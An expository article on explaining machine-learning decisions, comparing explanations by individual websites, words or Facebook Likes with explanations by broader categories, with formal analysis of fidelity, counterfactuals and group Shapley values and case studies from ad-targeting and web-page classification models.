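# High-level and low-level features in explanations of model decisions

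## Low-level and high-level features, and why explanations replace one with the other

An explanation of a model's decision can describe the same data at different levels of detail. Suppose an advertising company uses a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past cases, to score web users for a fashion ad based on the sites they have visited. One user scores high, sees the ad and asks why. The company could answer "you visited a shoe shop's site, an online fashion magazine and a blog about vintage dresses", or it could answer "you visit fashion sites". Both answers may be true of the user, but whether both correctly explain the model's score depends on what data the model received.

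A feature is one piece of information about a case. In browsing data, each website is a feature, with the value 1 if the user visited it and 0 if not. A single website is a low-level feature, meaning an input as the model receives it. "Fashion sites" is a high-level feature, a broader unit that stands for many low-level ones. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) drew this contrast between individual websites and website categories in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, and found that people's preference between them depends on the setting.

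Other kinds of data have the same two levels. An image classifier receives pixels, but its explanation may highlight a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. A text classifier receives words, and its explanation may use topics. A bank's model may receive single card purchases, while its explanation uses types of merchant. The parallel is imperfect. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that a patch exists only for the one image that contains it. A website category, however, applies to every user, so one badly drawn category distorts many explanations.

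### Many inputs, nearly all of them zero

Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as the sites they visit, the things they buy and the pages they like. These data are high-dimensional (they have very many features) and sparse (almost all the values are zero). The standard example is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which predicted personal traits of 58,466 Facebook users from the pages they had liked. There were 55,814 possible Likes, and users had 170 on average (the median was 68), so about 99.7% of the values were zero.

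The data are just as sparse when counted by page. About 10 million user-Like pairs, spread over 55,814 pages, give the average page about 180 fans, or 0.3% of the users. The number of fans is the feature's coverage, which is the number of cases in which the feature is present. A rule's coverage is the number of cases to which it applies.

Listing the strongest predictors of such a model explains few of its predictions, because each feature has low coverage. Kosinski and colleagues reported that the best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries". Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021), in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, object that these pages matter for only a small fraction of the users whom the model rates as highly intelligent, so the list explains nothing about the rest.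 Kosinski's team had similarly found that fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on popular but less informative pages such as "Britney Spears".

Listing every feature doesn't give a useful explanation either. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) considers a regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs, with 10,000 features. "All 10,000 features combine additively" correctly describes how the model works but gives the reader no idea why it made a particular prediction. Grouping the features into categories such as demographics, lab values, medications and lifestyle would help, but an arbitrary set of 10,000 features may have no natural groups.

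Developers could also train the model on fewer inputs, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ramon, Martens and colleagues draw this conclusion from earlier work, and they cite a comparison across 41 behavioural data sets in which many features contributed to the predictions. So developers tend to keep the low-level features in the model and simplify the explanation instead.

### From sites to categories

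The mapping is the rule that assigns each low-level feature to a high-level one. In its simplest form, it is a two-column table of sites and their categories. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives the corresponding formula, h(x) = Ax. Here x is the user's list of zeros and ones, and A is a grid of zeros and ones that marks which site belongs to which category. The result is the number of sites the user visited in each category. Dividing by the user's total turns these counts into shares, so someone who visited 50 sites, six of them about fashion, gets 12% for fashion.

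A metafeature is a high-level feature made by grouping a model's inputs. It is used to explain a model that learned from the low-level features. People can create hand-made metafeatures by grouping the inputs themselves, as when experts sort Facebook pages under headings such as "Machine Learning". Data-driven metafeatures come from an algorithm that finds which inputs occur together. When the inputs are websites, a classifier can also assign each one a category based on its content.

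More recent work uses language models to group low-level features. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to take a flat list of criteria for judging cover letters and group them by meaning rather than wording. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to small units extracted from a neural network's activity. Some of these units were uninteresting alone, even when correctly described, but formed meaningful patterns once a language model grouped them.

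Ramon, Martens and colleagues want metafeatures to be few in number, to have high coverage, to preserve the information behind the model's predictions, and to be understandable to people. Grouping achieves the first two almost automatically, since a user who has visited any fashion site counts towards "fashion". It doesn't guarantee the other two, because a category can combine sites that the model treats quite differently, and an algorithm can produce a group that nobody can sensibly name.

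### Does the model use the categories?

A user who reads "you see this ad because you visit fashion sites" cannot tell which of two quite different things happened.

Perhaps a program first turned the browsing history into category counts, and the model received only those counts and learned a large positive weight for "fashion". Replacing the user's three fashion sites with any three others in the category would then leave the score unchanged.

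The model may instead have learned a separate weight for each site, with high weights for the shoe shop and the magazine and weights near zero for most other fashion sites. Somebody would then have translated the sites into categories afterwards, only for the explanation. In that case, the same swap could make the ad disappear, even though the user visits fashion sites as much as before.

Researchers on neural networks call the high-level units "concepts" and make the same distinction. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, separates concepts that developers build into a model ("by design") from concepts extracted after training ("post hoc"). *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) explains the appeal of building them in: if all the information needed for a prediction has to pass through the concepts, an explanation that uses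 those concepts has a good chance of being true to the model. Explanations are mainly in doubt when they use categories that the model does not. Even when the model does use categories, an explanation can mislead if the mapping to them is wrong. If a cookery site is filed under fashion, "your fashion count was high" describes the model's input accurately but gives a false picture of the person.

Deployed advertising systems have tended to use low-level features. Perlich, Dalessandro and colleagues (2013), in *Machine learning for targeted display advertising*, describe a system at the company M6D whose inputs included tens of millions of web addresses, even after heavy reduction. To protect privacy, the system converted each address into a meaningless token and did not keep the original. Nobody could identify a site's name from such a model, let alone its category, without a separate record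 made before the conversion.

Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) describes a move in the same direction. Meta's earlier ad models relied on thousands of features designed by engineers, many of which summarized a person's actions over some period. The newer models learn from single events, such as liking a page or engaging with an ad. One of Meta's reasons for the change was that summaries lose detail, such as which attributes occurred together in one event. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the models were processing sequences of thousands of events per user. But an event can also include the ad's category, so these models receive both low-level and high-level features, and an explanation that gives a category as the reason could be partly true of them.

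In July 2026, Meta (2026) also described research on learned clusters of interests at several levels, from coarse clusters with plenty of data to fine ones with little. If ranking models come to use such clusters, an explanation that mentions interests could refer to something that affected the ranking, though someone would still have to describe the clusters in words.

An explanation can also replace high-level features with low-level ones. Kosinski and colleagues compressed 55,814 Likes into 100 components, each a weighted mixture of Likes, and predicted most traits from those components. Yet the examples they published were single Likes. This translation is possible because the final score is a weighted sum of components, which are themselves weighted sums of Likes. Multiplying the two sets of weights through gives every Like an exact weight in the score. This method doesn't work for a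 model that combines its inputs in more complicated ways.

### Three forms of explanation

The choice of level is separate from the choice of form. Feature importance gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose removal or change would have changed the decision. Surrogate rules are a short list of if-then rules that an algorithm has fitted to imitate a complex model. Each form works with sites or with categories:

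| Form | With individual sites | With categories |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The shoe shop contributed most to your score, followed by the magazine. | Fashion sites contributed most to your score, followed by beauty sites. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Had you not visited the shoe shop and the magazine, you would not have seen this ad. | Had you not visited any fashion sites, you would not have seen this ad. |
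| Surrogate rules | If a user visited the shoe shop and the magazine, the model selects that user. | If more than 10% of a user's sites are fashion sites, the model selects that user. |

Feature importance and counterfactuals usually explain one decision, while surrogate rules describe the model's behaviour over all users. For example, Ramon, Martens and colleagues report a rule for a model that predicts gender from Facebook Likes. The model tends to predict "female" when more than 2% of a person's Likes fall under "Fashion" and more than 2% under "Food".

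Counterfactual explanations suit sparse data because they can be short. The University of Antwerp's *Explaining predictive models* gives the hypothetical example of Anna, who has visited 85 of 50,000 places in New York and whom a model classifies as a tourist. If she had not visited Times Square and Dumbo, the model would classify her as a resident. Removing only one of the two would not change the prediction, so the explanation needs both, but it can omit the other 83 places.

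Removing a visit means changing a 1 to a 0, but images have no equivalent. How much an image patch seems to matter can depend on the colour used to cover patches. Sokol and Flach took a picture that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered all but one of its patches. The probability was still 77% when they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, but fell to 9% when they used black.

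### Comprehensibility, faithfulness and fidelity

Comprehensibility is how well the person who receives an explanation can understand and use it. Testing this requires human participants, so researchers often use a count instead, such as the number of rules in the explanation. Ramon, Martens and colleagues limited their explanations to 32 rules with at most five conditions each, and assumed without a user test that the metafeatures in them made sense.

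Higher-level features are not always easier to use. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's own projects with professionals. Child-welfare screeners had a model with over 400 features, and the team thought that adding up related ones, such as the counts of different kinds of abuse referral, would reduce some of the overload. Security analysts, by contrast, had a model that used summaries of network activity, but they found the raw log entries more useful because their job was to investigate the specific domains that a machine had contacted. These lessons come from practice rather than controlled comparisons.

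Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the inputs and reasoning the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful. That may be worse than one that convinces nobody. "You visit fashion sites" carries a mild version of this risk because it sounds right whichever sites the model responded to.

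Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through stand-in measures, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. For surrogate rules the usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the simple stand-in gives the same output as the model:

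fidelity = (number of cases where rules and model agree) / (number of all cases)

If the rules and the model agree on 850 of 1,000 users, fidelity is 85%. But if a model selects one user in a hundred for an ad, the rule "never select anyone" has 99% fidelity and explains none of the selections. Rules can also match a model's decisions without reflecting how it makes them. If people who visit the shoe shop nearly always visit beauty sites too, a rule about beauty sites can match the decisions of a model that doesn't use those sites at all.

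Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wrote the tension between a true explanation and a simple one into a formula. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction by looking for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the complex model, L measures how badly g imitates f on cases close to the one in question, π defines what counts as close, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The simple model does not have to use the complex model's own features. It can work with patches where f works with pixels, and that choice limits what any explanation can express, however well the search goes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, and no list of patches, present or absent, can convey it.

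## Formal analysis: what is lost when websites are grouped into categories

Let x be the list of sites a user has visited, and let f(x) be the model's decision, which is 1 if it selects the user for the ad and 0 if not. Let z = h(x) be the user's category profile, such as "two fashion sites and one news site". The mapping h is many-to-one, because different lists of sites can produce the same profile. An explanation in categories amounts to a rule g(z) that predicts the decision from the profile alone. Simple arithmetic gives a limit on how accurate such a rule can be.

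### The ceiling on fidelity

Suppose 100 users have the same profile and the model selects 60 of them. A category rule can't tell these users apart, so it has to give all 100 the same answer. The best answer is "selected", which is right for 60 users and wrong for 40. A rule that instead answers "selected" at random 60% of the time does worse, because it is right for only about 52 users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

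The best possible rule therefore gives each profile its majority answer. Adding up over all profiles gives the highest fidelity that any category rule can reach:

ceiling = Σ P(z) × max[P(f = 1 | z), P(f = 0 | z)]

Here P(z) is the share of users who have profile z, and P(f = 1 | z) is the share of those users whom the model selects. An invented group of 1,000 users shows the calculation:

| Profile | Users | Users the model selects | Best answer | Users it is right about |
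|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fashion sites | 500 | 0 | Not selected | 500 |
| One fashion site | 300 | 60 | Not selected | 240 |
| Two or more fashion sites | 200 | 120 | Selected | 120 |

The maximum is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. The rule "never select anyone" already reaches 82%, so the categories add only four percentage points.

Only a finer mapping, not a longer rule or a better algorithm, can raise this ceiling. Splitting a category never lowers the ceiling, and it raises it if the new parts have different majority answers. A coarser mapping can lower it. If the profile recorded only whether the user had visited any fashion site, the last two rows would merge into 500 users, of whom the model selects 180. The ceiling would drop to 82%, and the category would not help predict the decision.

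A high ceiling can also be meaningless. With many categories and exact percentages, nearly every user has a unique profile. A table that lists every profile with its decision has 100% fidelity on those users but does not explain the decisions. The formula also assumes that z contains only category information, but concept scores in neural networks can carry extra detail about the inputs, which researchers call concept leakage.

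Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, use a measure closely related to this ceiling for tables of numbers. They cut each numerical feature into ranges, which divides the data into boxes, and measure how mixed the outcomes in each box are. Quartile ranges, LIME's default for tables, are set without using the outcomes. A decision tree uses the outcomes to set the boxes, and on data about Boston house prices it needed only 80 boxes to beat a quartile grid that used 441. The equivalent for websites would be to group sites by how the model treats them. This would raise the ceiling, but a category such as "sites to which the model gives a high weight" would mean nothing to a user.

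### Comparing explanations of equal length

A complete list of sites and their weights has no such ceiling, but it is too long to read. LIME therefore limits explanations of text or images to at most K units. A short list of sites also loses information, so the fair comparison is with an equally short list of categories.

If a model selects anyone who has visited at least one of 100 luxury sites, and each site was visited by a different 0.2% of users, the model selects 20% of users. A list of five of these sites accounts for 1% of users and misses the other 19%, so its fidelity is 81%. The rule "visits luxury sites" has a fidelity of 100%.

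Now suppose the model selects only people who have visited one of five particular luxury sites. A list of those five sites predicts its decisions perfectly. The best category rule is "never select anyone", because the model selects only one in 20 of the people who visit luxury sites. So categories predict decisions better than a short list of sites when all the sites in a category affect the model's decisions in the same way, but worse when only a few of them matter. Finding out which case is closer to real models requires measurement.

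The method of choosing sites also matters. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) examined a linear model for a luxury retailer's ads, with several million web addresses as features. The test kept only the top k sites, set all the others to zero and counted how many users the model still selected. Lists of the sites with the largest weights accounted for only about half as many users as lists of the same length that also reflected how often people visited each site. Comparing categories with the largest-weight sites would therefore make the categories look better than they should.

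### Counterfactuals and cancellation

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) splits the definition of a counterfactual explanation into two conditions. Removing the set of features must change the decision, and removing only part of the set must not.

In a simple example, a linear model shows an ad to users whose score is at least 0.6. A user has visited a luxury fashion site (weight 0.7), a discount fashion site (0.1) and a news site (0.1), for a score of 0.9. Removing the luxury site lowers the score to 0.2, so the user no longer sees the ad, while removing both other sites lowers it only to 0.7, which is still above the threshold. The luxury site alone is the only counterfactual explanation at the level of sites.

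When websites are grouped into categories, removing "fashion" lowers the score to 0.1, which also changes the decision. The explanation "had you not visited any fashion sites, you would not have seen this ad" is true. But it includes the discount site, which didn't affect the decision, and a user who stopped visiting only that site would still see the ad. "Fashion" meets the second condition only because the explanation has to remove whole categories.

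In other cases the category is clearly better. Suppose a user has visited 20 fashion sites with a weight of 0.05 each, for a score of 1.0. Bringing the score below 0.6 requires removing nine sites, and any nine will do, so there are 167,960 equally good explanations. Each makes nine arbitrary sites look special. "Fashion" describes what the model responded to more accurately than any of these lists.

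Categories are most misleading when the weights inside them have opposite signs. Suppose a user has visited two fashion sites, one with a weight of +0.9 and the other with a weight of −0.8, and the user's other sites add 0.7, so the score is 0.8. Removing the whole fashion category lowers the score to 0.7, and the user still gets the ad, so fashion looks irrelevant. But removing only the +0.9 site would lower the score to −0.1, and the user would not get the ad.

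Cancellation also limits how accurate a category rule can be. Among users who have visited exactly one of these two sites and nothing else, the model selects those who visited the +0.9 site and rejects the rest. All of these users have the same category profile, "one fashion site", so if the two sites are equally popular, no category rule can match the model's decisions for more than half of them. Reporting a category's positive and negative contributions separately would at least reveal the problem.

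### Shapley values for sites and for categories

Feature importance raises a different difficulty because two reasonable ways to calculate a category's importance can give different results. Both use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produce a result together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the result.

Imagine adding a user's visits one at a time to an empty browsing history. Each visit gets credit for the change in the output when it is added. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

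φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out j, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the sets.

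Suppose a model selects users who have visited a bank's site and at least one of two news sites, A and B. One of these users has visited all three sites.

| Order of adding the visits | Visit that triggers the ad |
|---|---|
| Bank, A, B | A |
| Bank, B, A | B |
| A, Bank, B | Bank |
| A, B, Bank | Bank |
| B, Bank, A | Bank |
| B, A, Bank | Bank |

The bank triggers the ad in four of the six orders, so its value is 2/3. Each news site gets 1/6. Summing within categories gives finance 2/3 and news 1/3.

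The alternative is to treat the categories themselves as the players, which leaves only two orders. Whichever category comes second triggers the ad, so each gets 1/2. These values differ from the summed ones because the news sites can replace each other, while the bank has no replacement. With ten interchangeable news sites instead of two, the summed values would be 10/11 for finance and 1/11 for news, but the values for whole categories would stay at 1/2 each.

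*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proves that the two methods agree if the model's output is a sum of parts that each depend on only one category, and the categories are statistically independent. Real cases rarely meet both conditions, although the methods can sometimes agree without them. Independence matters because Jullum and colleagues estimate missing features from those that are present. If a missing visit counts as zero, as in the bank example, the first condition is enough.

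A linear score meets that condition, but a yes-or-no decision based on the score usually doesn't. The rule above is equivalent to giving the bank a weight of 0.4 and each news site 0.2, with a threshold of 0.6. Both methods divide the score of 0.8 into 0.4 for finance and 0.4 for news, and they differ only in how they explain the decision.

Researchers disagree about which method is right. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summed values, which take longer to compute and are not proper Shapley values for the groups. With 50 features in five groups, treating the groups as players cuts the computation by a factor of more than 10 trillion. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proves that treating groups as players is the only method that satisfies the standard Shapley conditions at group level. One condition is symmetry, which requires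 that groups with the same role get the same credit. Finance and news are both indispensable in the bank example, so each must get 1/2.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion on a different problem, how to pay the owners of data sets that trained a model. It adds the condition that a group's value must not depend on how everything outside the group is divided. It proves that only the sum of the individual values satisfies this condition together with versions of Shapley's conditions adapted to groups. In the bank example, splitting the two news sites into "national news" and "local news" raises the value of finance from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither the model nor the user's visits have changed. Summed values are therefore safer when the person who draws up the categories has an interest in the result.

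Neither method shows how individual features within a category contribute to a prediction. Jullum and colleagues explain a car-insurance model with three groups, one of which, "personal information", contains more than a dozen features. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, this group lowers the predicted chance of a claim. A customer might well want to know whether that is due to income, distance to work or gender, but the explanation doesn't show this.

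Importance values also leave out how features combine. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that two features get 1/2 each whether the decision needs both or either would be enough. A user who reads "finance 1/2, news 1/2" therefore cannot tell whether avoiding bank sites would stop the ad. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the bank site, the ad would not appear", gives the user that information.

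Even grouping the values of a single feature can change importance scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) kept one racial group separate, merged the others and trained a new classifier on each version of the data. The average importance of race fell in every version, and the importance of other features rose to make up the difference. Because the model was retrained each time, some of this shift could reflect a real change in what it used.

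In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used a fixed model that predicted from census data whether people earned over $50,000, and replaced their exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age ranges. In one version, everyone aged 44 to 90 counted as 67. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people tested. But depending on the version, 45% to 94% had a large change in the SHAP value for age although their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features barely changed, so a claim like "age mattered most" is much less affected by this kind of grouping than an exact SHAP value is. Patel points out that the model also received different ages, so the changes are not purely a fault of SHAP.

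### What it means to remove a category

All of these calculations compare the model's output with and without a category, so they need a definition of "without". LIME makes this definition explicit. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the case in an interpretable representation, a list of zeros and ones that records which understandable units are present. For a web user, the list could have one entry for each category the user has visited. LIME switches off random entries, converts each altered list back into a full input and runs the model on it. It then fits its simple model to the results.

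Translating a category back into individual sites requires a choice. For the user with the luxury site (0.7), the discount site (0.1) and the news site (0.1), deleting the fashion visits lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, an effect of 0.8. We could instead replace them with an average user's fashion visits. If 20% of users visit the luxury site and 50% the discount site, these contribute 0.19 on average, so the score becomes 0.29 and the effect falls to 0.61. Deletion compares the user with someone who visits no fashion sites, and replacement with someone who visits them at average rates. Both effects are correct, but an explanation that gives one without stating the comparison is incomplete.

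Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that the right comparison depends on who receives the explanation. A bank manager may be satisfied to learn that the bank rejected an application because the applicant's income was below average. The applicant may find a comparison with similar people whose applications succeeded more useful.

A poor choice of replacement can undermine a result altogether. As with the dog picture, average colours removed clearly less information than other ways of covering patches when Sokol and Flach ran a similar test on a large set of photographs. The problem grew as the patches got smaller, because a small patch is often nearly one colour. LIME uses average colours by default, so Sokol and Flach question a well-known demonstration in which it appeared to show that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The average colour of a patch of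 snow is off-white, so the replacement still looks like snow. Replacing a user's fashion visits with average ones could fail in the same way if most users visit the sites that matter to the model.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the practice of explaining a complex model after the fact with a simpler one. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the recipient cannot know which ones.

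Rudin's second argument is that an explanation may use features that the model does not, even when their outputs match. The example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such simple models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. By that standard, most category explanations of a model trained on individual sites are summaries.

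Rudin recommends building models that people can understand in the first place. Rudin finds that this usually sacrifices little accuracy when the data have a modest number of meaningful features. For example, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. Browsing data are harder to simplify this way because models tend to lose accuracy when developers cut the number of sites. Decisions based on browsing data also usually have lower stakes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which makes a similar case for interpretable models, lists online advertising among the low-stakes uses for which machine learning developed. The objection is stronger against a loan model that uses the same kind of data.

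However, the claim that explanations must be wrong holds only for simple models that are meant to copy complex ones. The statement "Had you not visited the luxury site, you would not have seen this ad" doesn't copy the model, and anyone with access to the model can check that it is exactly true.

But a true explanation may still reveal very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases, beyond what the prediction reveals. The paper proves that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and that counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. The same explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the tree is shallow or that the function cannot change too quickly.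 This partly supports Rudin, since explanations are most useful for models that are already fairly simple. It also suggests that explanations could easily be improved by telling people what kind of model made the decision.

Other replies accept that explanations are approximate but argue that they are still useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to idealised models in science, which are false in detail but help people who know their limits. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw an AI system's output with highlighted image regions than when they saw the output alone.

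These replies assume that whoever provides the explanation wants the recipient to understand. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations are of little use when the two sides have opposing interests, because many different explanations fit the same decision and the provider can choose among them. It suggests that outsiders examine the model instead. In the bank example, a company that wanted to play down its use of financial data could keep all news sites in one category and report finance as 1/2 rather than 2/3, and nobody could show that the number was wrong.

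## Case studies with data: explaining advertising models by individual websites and pages

Explanations that use categories lose detail, so they are justified only if they have some advantage over explanations that use individual features. Researchers have explained the decisions of several advertising models using individual words, websites or Facebook pages. Most of this work uses a method from a study on identifying web pages unsuitable for ads.

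### The words that block an ad

Advertisers don't want their ads to appear next to pornography or hate speech, so ad companies use models to detect and block unsuitable web pages. When a model blocks a harmless page, the page's owner may reasonably ask why. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) answer with a counterfactual explanation, which they define as a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the model's decision but removing only some of them does not. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han later extended this definition to other kinds of data.

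Martens and Provost tested the idea on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. One page contained 89 different words and scored 0.89, and any score above zero counts as adult. Removing the words "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" brought the score just below zero.

Trying every set of words would take too long, since a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. The search is therefore greedy. It first removes one word at a time and records the new score. If no single removal changes the classification, it takes the word that lowered the score most and tries removing it together with each of the others. It continues from the set that has lowered the score most so far, skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found, and stops after 30 rounds.

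For a linear model, the search always finds an explanation of the smallest possible size, because it removes words in order of how much they add to the score. If it has to remove the top four words to change the decision, then no set of three would have been enough, since no other three words lower the score by more than the top three. For a nonlinear model, the search may miss the smallest explanation, because a word's effect can depend on which other words are present.

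With explanations limited to 30 words, the search explained the linear model's decisions on 84% of the pages tested. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words, a tiny part of the vocabulary but still a lot to read. Explanations for wrongly flagged pages averaged only nine words, which helps because people are most likely to ask about those pages.

Explanations of the whole model did much worse. A decision tree with 327 nodes agreed with the model on only 87% of pages. Martens and Provost also tried listing the words with the largest weights, but the list had to include more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the flagged pages. The explanations for 100 individual pages used 810 different words, some of them Spanish.

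An explanation can use familiar words and still not give a sensible reason. The model flagged one harmless page as adult, and the explanation was "searches" and "airline", which make no sense as evidence of pornography. A developer can see from these words that something is wrong with the model or its training data, whereas a broader label such as "adult vocabulary" would have hidden the mistake.

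### From words to websites

Martens and Provost suggested that the same method would work for web users, treating each user as a document and the sites they visited as its words. They added that the method would be useless if a company had irreversibly scrambled the sites' addresses, as M6D did.

In *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) tried the search on 13 data sets, ten of them behavioural. For one of the behavioural data sets, models predicted gender from Facebook Likes. The test users had about 83 Likes each, but the median explanation for a linear model contained only three. So explanations based on behavioural data can be much shorter than those for adult web pages.

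The greedy search did worse on a neural network trained on the same Likes, explaining only 70% of the predictions by removing at most 30 pages. An alternative method, which ranked the pages with LIME and removed them in order until the prediction changed, explained 94%. Ramon and colleagues found that in some nonlinear models, removing any one feature leaves the score unchanged. This can happen when several pages can substitute for each other. The greedy search then has to pick a page at random, and in this test it stopped after 50 rounds. LIME avoids the problem because it removes many pages at once.

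### Ranking a luxury retailer's websites

An advertiser may also want to know which sites matter across all users. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* compared four rankings of the sites in the luxury retailer's model. One used each site's coefficient (its weight in the model) and another used its coverage. The other two measured each site's role in the decision to select a user, one with counterfactual explanations and the other with approximate Shapley values, and added up the results over all users.

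| Ranking | Top five sites |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | BCBG, Stuart Weitzman, Kate Spade, Talbots, Christian Louboutin |
| Coverage | Answers.com, eBay, HuffPost, ABC News, About.com |
| Counterfactual | eBay, Kate Spade, BCBG, Stuart Weitzman, Restoration Hardware |
| Shapley | BCBG, Kate Spade, eBay, Stuart Weitzman, Restoration Hardware |

The paper repeats its top-k test, which sets every site outside the top k to zero, for increasing values of k and plots the results as an "explanation curve". At almost every value of k, the counterfactual and Shapley rankings explained about twice as many users as the coefficients did. Ranking by coverage also takes visitor numbers into account, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from the counterfactuals or Shapley values themselves.

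The curve also doesn't count users whom a short list selects but the full model rejects. Such errors could occur because setting the other sites to zero removes those with negative weights too.

eBay came first in the counterfactual ranking but only 17th by coefficient. Its share of the total importance was 7% by the first measure and 0.17% by the second, a difference of about 40 times. This matters for anyone who wants to summarise the model in categories. The five sites with the largest coefficients all sell fashion, so "fashion sites" looks like an obvious summary. But that label leaves out eBay, the site that explains the most decisions according to the counterfactual ranking.

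The counterfactual and Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.97, while their correlations with the coefficient ranking were between 0.60 and 0.75. The agreement between the first two is only weak evidence that either ranking is right, although the paper presents it as striking because the two methods have different origins. Both methods used the same weights, threshold and users, and the Shapley version measured how often a site tips a user over the threshold, which is close to what a counterfactual measures.

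### An ad for people over 50

Fernández-Loría and colleagues looked at individual decisions instead. They had data on 587,745 Facebook users in the United States and kept the 10,822 pages that at least 1,000 users had liked. In their scenario, a fictitious firm wants to advertise to people over 50, but many users don't reveal their age. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, uses each user's Likes to predict whether they are over 50. The firm targets the 1% of users with the highest probabilities, those above 41.1%.

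One of the targeted users was 34 years old and had 64 Likes. The model estimated a 42% chance that this person was over 50. The team ran SHAP five times to find the three pages that mattered most to the decision. The runs returned eight different pages in total, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared every time. Elvis Presley's appeared in three runs, and "The Hobbit" in one.

The top three pages varied between runs because SHAP estimated the values from a sample of 4,100 combinations of pages. With eight times as many samples, the top three stayed the same in every run, but each run took 21 seconds instead of three. In a further test with 500 targeted users, those with the most Likes usually had only one page that appeared in the top three of all five runs.

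This instability also depends on what SHAP is explaining, which here was the yes-or-no decision. For the weighted sum behind the probability, a program could calculate exact Shapley values from the page weights, without sampling. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue that users want to know about the decision, and a page can affect the score without changing the decision.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found similar instability in repeated SHAP runs on loan, income and diabetes data, which have far fewer features than Facebook Likes data. For one type of neural network, disagreement about the top three features exceeded the study's baseline in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the data set. The SHAP values changed little, but small changes can reorder features of similar importance.

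The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and gave the same answer every time it was run. It found that removing any one of five pages would have stopped the ad: Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or Brain Pickings (a blog about books and ideas). Removing one page was enough because the user was only about one percentage point above the threshold. Across the 500 users, the explanations were longer for people with many Likes but were still short compared with the number of pages they had liked.

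An explanation that named only Paul McCartney would make him sound more special than he was. A category such as "veteran musicians" would cover four of the five pages but leave out Brain Pickings.

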